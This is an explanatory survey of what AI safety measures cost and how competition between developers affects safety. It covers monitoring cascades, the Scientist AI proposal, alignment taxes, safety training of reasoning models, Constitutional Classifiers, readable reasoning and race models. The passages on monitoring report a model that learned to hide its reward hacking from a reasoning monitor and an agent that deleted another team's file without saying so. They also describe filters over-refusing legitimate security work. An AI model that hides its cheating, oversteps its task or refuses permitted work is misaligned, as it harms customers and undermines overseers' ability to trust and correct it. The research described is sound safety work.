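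Cost and timing matter more in a developer's plan. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AGI. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they mostly chose measures that a developer can quickly add to current training methods. Other approaches they considered might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. In Kokotajlo's terms, they prioritized date competitiveness. They still recommend that others invest in slower research, such as formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check how a system behaves.

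Shah and colleagues also consider how some safety measures would affect the product. Removing a dangerous ability from a model entirely would be ideal, but nobody has found a reliable way to do it, and it may damage legitimate uses too much to be practical. Limiting how freely a system explores during training can stop it from finding unintended ways to earn its reward, but it can also stop it from finding creative solutions. They want researchers to measure such trade-offs and find designs that offer more safety for the same loss of usefulness.

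Their monitoring plan shows how a developer might keep costs down. A cheap monitor checks everything the model does and passes only suspicious or unclear cases to an expensive one. As a made-up example, suppose the cheap check costs 2% as much as the action it examines, the expensive check costs as much as the action itself, and 3% of actions need both. Monitoring would then add 5% to the total cost, whereas using the expensive monitor on every action would double it.

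The plan also weakens the 2014 objection to external constraints. Shah and colleagues would treat an AI system like an employee the company does not fully trust, limiting its access and recording its actions. They expect AI systems to do more specialised jobs than people do, so the company can withhold permissions that a job doesn't require. Such a constraint takes away little that the customer wants. It should work less well for a general assistant, which may need access to almost everything its owner uses.

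Even a cheap measure may achieve little if only one company adopts it. Shah and colleagues point out that when one developer blocks misuse and others do not, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. Their plan does not cover competition between developers, and they call governance at least as important as the technical work. Their judgments about practicality carry weight because they know what a leading company can build into its products. But they work at a company that intends to keep building AGI, which gives them a reason to prefer measures compatible with that.

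The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, makes no specific policy recommendations, but it does give evidence about what companies have already adopted. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage risks as their models become more capable. Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. Publishing a framework costs far less than following one, so the count is weak evidence that companies will accept expensive safeguards. Somewhat better evidence in the report is that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

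Such frameworks also exist outside the Western companies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November review, cites the second version of a risk management framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. A developer may be more willing to accept a safeguard if its foreign rivals accept it too.

### A design that gives up agency

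*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger comes from AI agents. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it, a design that makes the trade-off between safety and usefulness unusually clear. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, also chairs the international report.

In their account, an agent needs intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have very little ability to act, and have no goals. One part, the world model, produces theories that explain the available data and weighs how probable each one is. The other part, the inference machine, uses those theories to estimate the probability that a proposed answer to a question is true. In symbols,

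$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_i P(T_i \mid D) \times P(Y \mid X, T_i)$$

where $X$ is the question, $Y$ the proposed answer, $D$ the data and each $T_i$ a theory. Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. One theory of how the drug works has a probability of 70% and implies a 90% chance of success. Its rival has a probability of 30% and implies a 20% chance. The answer is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2$, or 69%.

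Each question has only one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. It would also keep no memory between questions. Developers can ask it to predict what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, which removes any reward for self-fulfilling predictions. The system would distinguish "someone wrote this" from "this is true", whereas a model that imitates human text may repeat people's errors and lies.

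A real system would only approximate the correct probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues accept that goals might emerge in unexpected ways. They argue that this is unlikely because the method halves a theory's prior probability for each extra bit of description, so a theory that needed ten extra bits to encode a hidden goal would start out 1,024 times less probable. They also expect more computing power to bring the answers closer to the correct ones, which would make the system safer as it became more capable. No one has shown this for a system as capable as the leading models, and the group says the question needs more research.

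### Would a system that only answers questions be useful enough?

Bengio and colleagues expect the Scientist AI to be valuable in science, where much of the work is forming theories and choosing experiments to test them. In the drug example, it could propose an experiment whose result depends on which theory is correct. People would run the experiment and add the result to the data. The Scientist AI could also help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible, with less risk that the AI helping them has aims of its own.

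The Scientist AI resembles Hubinger's microscope AI in leaving decisions to people, but its users would not need to extract knowledge from inside a neural network. They would read explanations in ordinary or formal language and could ask for more detail. Training may be more expensive, however. The full version needs a new training method, and it has to start from scratch because a model that has already learned to imitate people may have picked up their goals. A company would have to write off much of what it has spent on its current models or pay for a second system alongside them.

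The main commercial objection is that buyers want agents. A Scientist AI could estimate which flight is least likely to be late, but the traveller would still have to book it. Everitt and colleagues reported an earlier form of this dispute. Eric Drexler, a researcher who studies future technologies, had argued that specialised AI tools could together reach superhuman ability without any of them being an agent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Gwern Branwen replied that the incentive to give such tools more general abilities would be too strong to resist, because an AI system is more useful when people can hand more tasks to it. The success of commercial agents since then supports this reply.

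Bengio and colleagues largely accept this account of the incentives. They write that competition between companies and between countries favours AI systems that act more independently. They also accept that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, acting on the answer and feeding the result back into the next question. Preventing this would take security measures and laws as well as good design. In 2014, Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly considered question-answering AGIs a useful step but not a solution, because owners could easily turn them into agents and many would have reasons to.

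But developers could also sell the Scientist AI as a guardrail to people who want agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. Developers could adapt an existing language model for the first version and switch to the full design later, so the guardrail need not be late. A company that sells agents might buy a guardrail to avoid expensive accidents without giving up its product.

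Such a guardrail would have to be very accurate to be competitive. If an agent takes 200 actions to finish a task and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, only about 13% of tasks run without an interruption, assuming the errors are independent. If it wrongly blocks one harmless action in 10,000, 98% do. A company could reduce the interruptions by raising the level of risk at which the guardrail blocks an action, but more harmful actions would then get through. A company that bears only part of the harm would be tempted to raise the level too far.

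Bengio and colleagues also hope that a safe alternative would make it easier for countries to agree on regulation, since they could restrict dangerous agents and still have many of the benefits of AI, which is similar to the lesson of DDT and CFCs. Whether a safe alternative would help in this way depends on how much of AI's value comes from knowledge, such as new medicines, and how much from having machines do the work. If most of the value is in the work, countries would give up a great deal by relying on the Scientist AI, and an agreement would be nearly as hard to reach as one to stop building AGI.

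### How reliable are these judgments?

All these assessments of adoption are expert opinion, mostly about designs that nobody has tried at scale. Everitt and colleagues described a breakthrough in proving facts about a neural network's behaviour, but that network had only 300 nodes of the relevant kind, far fewer than any commercial language model. Shah and colleagues say that researchers are still far from understanding a model well enough to certify that all its outputs will be safe. The Scientist AI was a research plan when its inventors argued that it would be useful, so they had no customers or running costs to report.

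Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that people become good at prediction when they quickly learn whether they were right, which rarely happens with forecasts about AGI. The same is true of forecasts about which safety methods companies will use. In 2014 they doubted that reinforcement learning could make an AGI safe, because people can only rely on it while they control the rewards. Companies later used it on nearly all their leading models because it made the models more useful. The doubt may still be correct for much more powerful systems, but doubts about its safety did not prevent companies from adopting it.

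The surveys are more reliable about what kind of drawback a design has than about how large it is. Anyone can work out that confinement limits what an AGI can do, or that a second monitor uses more computing power. Whether the loss is 1% or 50% depends on the model, the task and the skill of the engineers, and developers can only find out by building the safeguard and measuring the loss.

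## How much do safety measures cost when the cost is measured?

In tests on working language models, the measured costs of several safety measures ranged from about 1% more computing power to the loss of two thirds of a model's reasoning score. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted as a cost and which model they used for comparison.

### Leike's three taxes

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI when it released ChatGPT, divides the alignment tax into three kinds. The performance tax is any drop in the model's performance after alignment. The development tax covers researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who give feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into one aligned enough to release. The same safety measure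 can have a low tax of one kind and a high tax of another.

Researchers usually report the performance tax in benchmark points, but a customer can't easily tell what a drop of four points is worth. Leike suggests asking instead how much more computing power the aligned model needs at the time of use to do as well as the original:

$$T = \frac{C_{\text{aligned}} - C_{\text{original}}}{C_{\text{original}}}$$

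where each $C$ is the computing power spent on running a model to reach the same level of performance.

If the aligned model catches up with the original by always writing two answers and submitting the better one, it does twice as many runs, so the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers, but only on a tenth of its tasks, then over ten tasks it does nine single runs and one set of four. That makes 13 runs instead of the original's ten, so the tax is 30%. Leike gives 40% for this case because he counts all four runs on the task that needs them, not just the three extra ones.

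This measure works only where extra attempts help. If the original model solves 80% of a set of problems and the aligned one solves 60%, two independent attempts by the aligned model will include a right answer 84% of the time. The tax is then at most 100%, provided that something, such as a program that tests code, can pick out the right answer. If nothing can, the second attempt doesn't help, and the aligned model may never match the original.

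Leike thinks that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, since customers who connect their software to a model can easily switch to another. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them than DALL·E 2. Leike notes that the products differed in other ways too, so the example shows only a correlation.

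### What InstructGPT cost

OpenAI published some of the earliest measurements for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, which it made by training GPT-3 on human feedback to follow instructions. The training made the model worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the new training.

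Others later tried different repairs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison in which model merging worked best. Merging combines the internal settings of several versions of a model, and it too left a small loss.

Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Little of this was for training compute, which by OpenAI's figures was less than 2% of what GPT-3 used. Most of the rest went on things like hiring and managing the people who rated answers, building the software and paying researchers. Such costs depend little on the size of the model. If they came to 10% of GPT-3's cost, they would come to only 1% of the cost of a model ten times as expensive, although Leike expects developers to spend more on aligning a more valuable model.

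The delay also shrank with practice. People write example answers, the model learns from them, people compare its new answers, and so on, with each step waiting on the one before. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time of Leike's essay, OpenAI could reuse enough data and code to get a fairly good model in three months.

### Reasoning models that reason less well

In 2024, companies began to sell reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety training substantially reduced the reasoning ability of such models. The researchers trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. One version of the training data paired each question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, and the other with long reasoning about the request. The researchers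 then tested the model on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions it answered harmfully.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on a smaller model in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. The two groups averaged scores from different reasoning tests, so the scores are comparable only within each model.

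| Model | Safety training | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | Long reasoning | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| s1.1-7B | None | 57.8 | 55.1% |
| s1.1-7B | Short refusals | 18.5 | 1.2% |
| s1.1-7B | Short refusals, reworded by the model itself | 48.7 | 1.9% |

Before reasoning training, the larger model scored 40.8 on the same tests and gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions. Reasoning training made it much more capable and much less safe. Training on short refusals then removed nearly all the harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been at the start, so a company would have lost all the reasoning gains it had paid for.

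The safety training had a severe performance tax, even though it took only ten minutes on eight GPUs, or fifteen with the long reasoning, and so had almost no development tax.

On the 30 questions of a mathematics competition, the larger model's score fell from 12 to 4 after training on short refusals. With the long reasoning, it still solved 9. These scores can be converted roughly into Leike's unit by assuming that every attempt has the same independent chance of success and that somebody can recognise a correct answer. To get back to 12, the model would then need four attempts at each question after training on short refusals, a tax of 300%, and two with the long reasoning, a tax of 100%. Both figures are probably too low, because real questions differ in difficulty and a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard ones.

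The drop in test scores also varied between models. A reasoning model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lost only one point on the science test after training on the long reasoning, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A model called LIMO lost eight points on the same test and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model's score fell so little because a closely related model had written the training examples.

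Xie and colleagues tested this explanation by having the model put each safety example into its own words before being trained on it, so that the examples resembled what it would naturally write. The reasoning score then fell by 9 points instead of 39. On a wider set of safety tests, the share of safe responses fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. With another collection of examples, rewording recovered only 3 of the 17 points lost. Much of the loss in reasoning in the earlier experiment therefore came from badly matched training data and had little to do with a conflict between safety and reasoning.

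Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tackle the conflict itself. At each step of training, one set of changes to the model would improve its safety and another would improve its reasoning. Write these as directions $g_s$ and $g_r$. When they point partly against each other, the method removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

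For example, if reasoning improves in the direction $(1, 0)$ and safety training would change the model by $(-1, 2)$, the dot product $g_s \cdot g_r$ is $-1$. The corrected change is $(0, 2)$, which keeps only the part of the safety training that doesn't harm reasoning.

The reasoning loss almost disappeared. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) fell from 65.5 to 64.8 on general tests, while its safety score rose from 44 to 93. A model twice that size gained half a point on the same tests, and its safety score rose steeply to 94. The researchers also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge.

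However, the training also increased wrong refusals. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts that look harmful before the training and 22.3% after it. Without extra training on harmless examples, the second figure would have been 47.7%. Training the largest model also used 1,024 specialised chips for 500 steps. A developer may therefore find the method expensive to run or annoying to customers even if a paper reports almost no loss of reasoning ability.

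### Filters around the model

Developers can also add a filter without changing the model itself. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that read the conversation and block dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. They learn what to block from examples that another model writes according to a list of rules.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of its filter, designed only for robustness, would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. The team then widened the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model as the filter. Compared with using no filter, the improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computing cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut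 the share of successful attacks from 86% to under 5%.

The refusal figure is approximate because it is based on only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It is also an average over all kinds of users, and the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost with the arrangement that Shah and colleagues recommend for monitoring, a cheap check backed by an expensive one. In an intermediate design, the cheap filter cost about a third as much to run as the expensive one and passed on about a tenth of conversations. If running the expensive filter once costs 1 unit, the cheap filter cost 0.33 units per conversation and the expensive one averaged 0.1, so the cheap filter accounted for 77% of the total. To make the first stage almost free, the team then replaced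 the cheap filter with a probe, a small calculation on the internal signals that the main model already produces as it writes.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% more computing power and refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use. At that rate, it would wrongly refuse about 500 in a million harmless requests, while the first version would have refused about 3,800. People paid to attack the new system made 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

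Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving, but they compare against a filter of their own that cost 50% more than the 2025 version. Compared with the 2025 version, the overhead fell by a factor of about 24, from 23.7% to 1%. Part of that fall may come from a change of model, because a filter of fixed cost adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. The 23.7% was for a filter on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 1% is for Claude Opus 4, which costs more to run.

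Anthropic researchers have judged the same costs differently. Sharma and colleagues called the 2025 figures compatible with practical deployment, while Cunningham and colleagues wrote in 2026 that those figures had limited deployment. A cost that seems moderate in a research paper may seem high to people who pay for every conversation, or once a cheaper alternative exists.

An average can also hide a heavy burden on a few users. If 1% of users work in computer security and a filter wrongly refuses 5% of their requests and nobody else's, the overall rate of wrong refusals is 0.05%. Security researchers complained about something like this in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted public version of a model known for its hacking ability. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who found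 that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post. Another specialist reported that asking for secure code triggered the filter, which sent the task to a different model.

Anthropic added another filter when the model returned on July 1 after a withdrawal. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in over 99% of cases the filter blocks the attack that had alarmed the US government. To judge whether the filter was worth adding, one would also need to know how often it blocks security specialists who use the model to defend their own systems.

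### Readable reasoning and filtered training data

A reasoning model's written steps give people a chance to notice bad intentions before the model acts on them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had one model monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning and 60% when it could see only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. They concluded that developers should avoid training the reasoning to look good and should accept any resulting loss of performance or polish, which they call the "monitorability tax".

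OpenAI has since found that the tax can take the form of extra computing power. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models are generally easier to monitor when they reason at greater length. A developer can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get work of the same quality that is easier to monitor. However, the smaller model may use more computing power in total. With invented numbers, if it uses a quarter as much per word but has to write six times as many words, it uses 1.5 times as much overall, which is a monitorability tax of 50%.

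Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material useful for biological weapons. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of performance on unrelated tests. The models also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material far better than models that had only been trained to refuse.

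These models are much smaller than commercial ones, but the percentage should fall as models get larger, because the work of filtering grows with the amount of text, while the work of training grows with the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model. The larger drawback is probably that filtering makes the model less useful, since vaccine researchers need some of the same biology as weapon makers. Removing too much from the training text is also slow to correct, because the company has to train the model further or start again, whereas it can loosen an overcautious filter on conversations in an afternoon.

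### When alignment improves the product

For many customers, alignment improves the product, although all these measurements treat it as a loss. A pretrained model is hard to use because it continues a text rather than helping the user. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 models of similar size. On average, people even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. If the computing power needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its size, the smaller model gave answers people liked better with less than a hundredth of the computing power, which is a tax of about −99% in Leike's unit.

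Leike adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may carry their own tax. InstructGPT's popularity shows that customers value a model that follows instructions, but it is weak evidence of whether companies will pay for behaviour that mainly protects other people, such as refusing to help with a weapon.

Cheating by AI agents is a useful test because it harms customers and worries safety researchers. An agent cheats, or "hacks its reward", when it finds a way to appear successful without doing the job properly. A customer who pays for working software and gets software that only passes the tests has lost money. Cheating may also be an early sign of worse misbehaviour. Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато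 менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public comparison of how often agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on this test and reports the average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

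| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least, is one of the most capable models on the market, and OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest cheating rates. Astra also did better than Gemini 4 Neon in Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. These results are evidence that developers don't have to choose between a strong model and an honest one, since the leading models would be expected to do badly if avoiding cheating required a large sacrifice of ability.

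A comparison between companies is much weaker evidence that honesty doesn't reduce a model's performance. Suppose one company's model would score 90 on a test of ability without safety training and scores 85 with it, while a poorer company's model scores 70 without safety training. The safer model scores higher, even though safety training lowered its score by five points. The comparison includes only the 85 and the 70. Calculating the loss also requires the 90, which only the first company could measure.

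It is also unclear what causes what. A rich company can afford both a better model and more safety work, and a more capable model may cheat less because it can finish more tasks honestly. Rates for Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a company's attitude to safety can't explain everything. A model's size, age and training method probably matter as well.

Results also depend on what counts as cheating and how it is detected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside a task's permitted scope or does something the rules prohibit. Its tests use another model to read everything the tested model did. AISI treats the resulting rates as minimums because this monitor misses some cases, and in any test of this kind, a model that cheated more subtly would look more honest.

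A better experiment would train two copies of the same pretrained model with equal computing power, one of them with additional work against cheating, and compare how much useful work each does per dollar. Huang and colleagues did something close to this for refusals, but on small open models. The leading companies could do it for their own products, but they also have the most reason to withhold an embarrassing result.

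### Cheap safeguards and stronger systems

The condition for adopting a safe design was $c < \Delta p \times L_{\text{dev}}$, where $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the probability of disaster. The experiments measure $c$, but none measures $\Delta p$ for a catastrophe. Instead, they count refused questions, blocked attacks and honest test runs. A filter that adds 1% to the cost of a model may be well worth it as a defense against would-be poisoners and still do nothing about a system that works against its owners.

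Leike expects today's methods to stop working at some point, because training on human feedback depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. When a model does work that people struggle to judge, they will need help from other AI systems, and the tools for doing this well were still under development when he wrote. We therefore can't assume that the fall from nine months to three will continue. Three months is how long it takes to repeat a known procedure, and a new one might take years to find.

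Xie and colleagues found that as few as ten examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse harmful requests. Their explanation is that the model had already learned what harm looks like, and the training only prompted it to use that knowledge. This may be why refusals in particular are easy to train. Making a very capable system honest about things nobody can check is a different problem, and ten examples are unlikely to solve it.

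High measured costs don't reliably predict future costs either. *Safety Tax* reported a reasoning loss of up to 31 points, but within two years other researchers had nearly eliminated it in models of several sizes. The published cost of a safeguard that already works is often an upper limit, because engineers later find ways to reduce it. But nobody can yet say how much a safeguard for superhuman systems would cost, because none is known to work.

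AI may end up doing the research to find such a safeguard, and Leike thinks developers could accept a far higher performance tax for this work. An AI system that does alignment research inside a company doesn't have to compete for customers. Suppose an unaligned system could do the research needed for each new generation of models for 1% of that generation's development budget. With a performance tax of 1,000%, an aligned system would cost eleven times as much, which is still only 11% of the budget. This assumes that the tax doesn't grow much from one generation to the next. Slow research is harder to accept than expensive research, since a company whose alignment research falls behind its models has to delay the models or release them without the research.

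## When does competition lead developers to cut safety?

A developer that delays for safety loses more when a rival is close behind, and economists and political scientists have built formal models of how much safety developers give up in that situation. Many of these models start from the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

### A race with one winner

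In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus $s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, $1-e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is the level of enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

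Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the rival can overtake only by going slightly below $s-\Delta$. Overtaking is then worth about $s-\Delta$ to the rival, because that is the chance that its own AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The rival therefore stays behind as long as

$$(1-e)\,s \ge s-\Delta, \quad\text{which means}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

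The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win, which is $s=\Delta/e$, or 1 if that is smaller. If the leader has capability 1.0 and its rival has 0.8, the gap $\Delta$ is 0.2. When enmity $e$ is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. When $e$ is 0.25, it chooses 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%. If the teams are exactly equal, any enmity drives safety to zero, because each team can always win by being slightly less careful than the other.

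*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula as a limiting case of a more general model. It also shows that the rival chooses a safety level of $(1-e)\Delta/e$ when the leader is short of full safety. In the example with $e=0.25$, that level is 0.6. The rival then scores $0.8-0.6=0.2$, the same as the leader's $1.0-0.8$, so the leader could not be more careful without being overtaken.

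To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues let chance give each team a capability between 0 and $\mu$. A high $\mu$ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, which always makes the race safer. For $\mu=2$, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, $e=1$ | 5 teams, $e=1$ | 2 teams, $e=0.5$ | 5 teams, $e=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
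| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, partly because the best two teams are likely to be closer in capability. But it can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own. At $\mu=10$ and $e=1$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. This happens because only teams that know they are weak take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

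Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. The race is safest when no team knows even its own capability, and they thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this situation. But revealing rivals' capabilities to teams that already know their own can reduce the risk when both $\mu$ and $e$ are low. With two teams, $\mu=0.5$ and $e=0.25$, the risk falls from 73% to 42%.

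### When the better team can still lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins. In real research, a weaker team may get lucky. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore give each side a probability of winning:

$$\Pr(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\exp(m k_i)}{\exp(m k_i)+\exp(m k_j)}$$

where $k_i$ and $k_j$ are the two scores and $m$ is how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5% chance of winning at $m=1$ and a 99% chance at $m=50$. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains a team very little, and both sides stay careful. Risk generally rises as the race becomes more decisive.

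This also changes the result about information. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, open knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when $m$ is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer because it prevents a state from wrongly thinking it is behind. In *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI companies regularly published results about capabilities and still invested significantly in safety research, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. They attribute this to uncertainty about which research will succeed. Companies may also have invested in safety because some of that work improves the product.

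Their historical example of a mistaken fear is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, and by 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles within two years. The United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. In the satellite race, by contrast, the United States was responding to a real Soviet achievement. The Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik in October 1957, when the two countries were close in capability, and the United States rushed to launch a satellite within four months. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit.

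Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's AI can cause a disaster too. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it has less reason to be careful. A weaker side also has a reason to be more careful, because its choices now matter even if it loses. The incentive to be less careful is stronger, so the expected risk of disaster rises. Safety can fall to half of what it would be if only the winner's AI could cause a disaster. This can happen when neither side knows its capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both sides contribute equally to the risk.

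Sometimes, though, a narrower gap is safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, studies states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is behind usually waits if the rivalry is moderate or it has little chance of winning. But a capable state that is behind a bitter enemy may gamble on an unsafe version, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. The gap can make the state that is behind desperate, whereas in Armstrong's race it protects everyone because the leader can use it to be careful.

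### When safety gets cheaper

Full safety in Armstrong's race costs a whole unit of capability, which is a lot when the leader is ahead by 0.2. Suppose instead that each unit of safety costs $k$. The same derivation then gives

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{k\,e}$$

With $\Delta=0.2$ and $e=1$, halving $k$, the performance lost per unit of safety, raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4, and at $k=0.2$ the leader can be completely safe. The leader gives up the same total performance in each case. If engineers can cut a safeguard's overhead by a factor of twenty, as some have done with filters, even a narrow lead could be enough to offset it.

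But a developer may prefer to use the savings to go faster. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer systems. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces the same tool, describes a hypothetical safety breakthrough that every company learns about, yet the systems they deploy remain just as risky. The cause is risk compensation, or taking more risk because an activity has become safer. People are said to do this with seat belts and bicycle helmets too, but competition makes the effect stronger.

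Suppose a company spends 30 units of computing power on safety and its system has a 10% risk of disaster. A breakthrough then makes safety research twice as productive. The company can keep spending 30 and cut the risk to 5%, or it can move 15 of those units to making the system more capable and leave the risk at 10%. It may well choose the second option if it expects its rivals to do the same.

Risk compensation stops when spending more on performance no longer helps a company. A reckless company may already be at that limit, so safety improvements would simply make its system safer. A fairly careful company has more room to trade safety for performance, so small improvements may make its system little safer until safety becomes cheap enough for the company to reach the limit too. Improvements could even increase total risk, though Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice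 because it requires restrictive assumptions. A related effect, which can occur without a rival, is the "dangerous valley" in the first section, where a company deploys a somewhat safer system but wouldn't deploy a very unsafe one.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the gain competition might take away. In the model, three AI companies compete from the time AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its computing power among serving customers, safety and capability research. In the baseline, the companies use 50% for capability research and 5% for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

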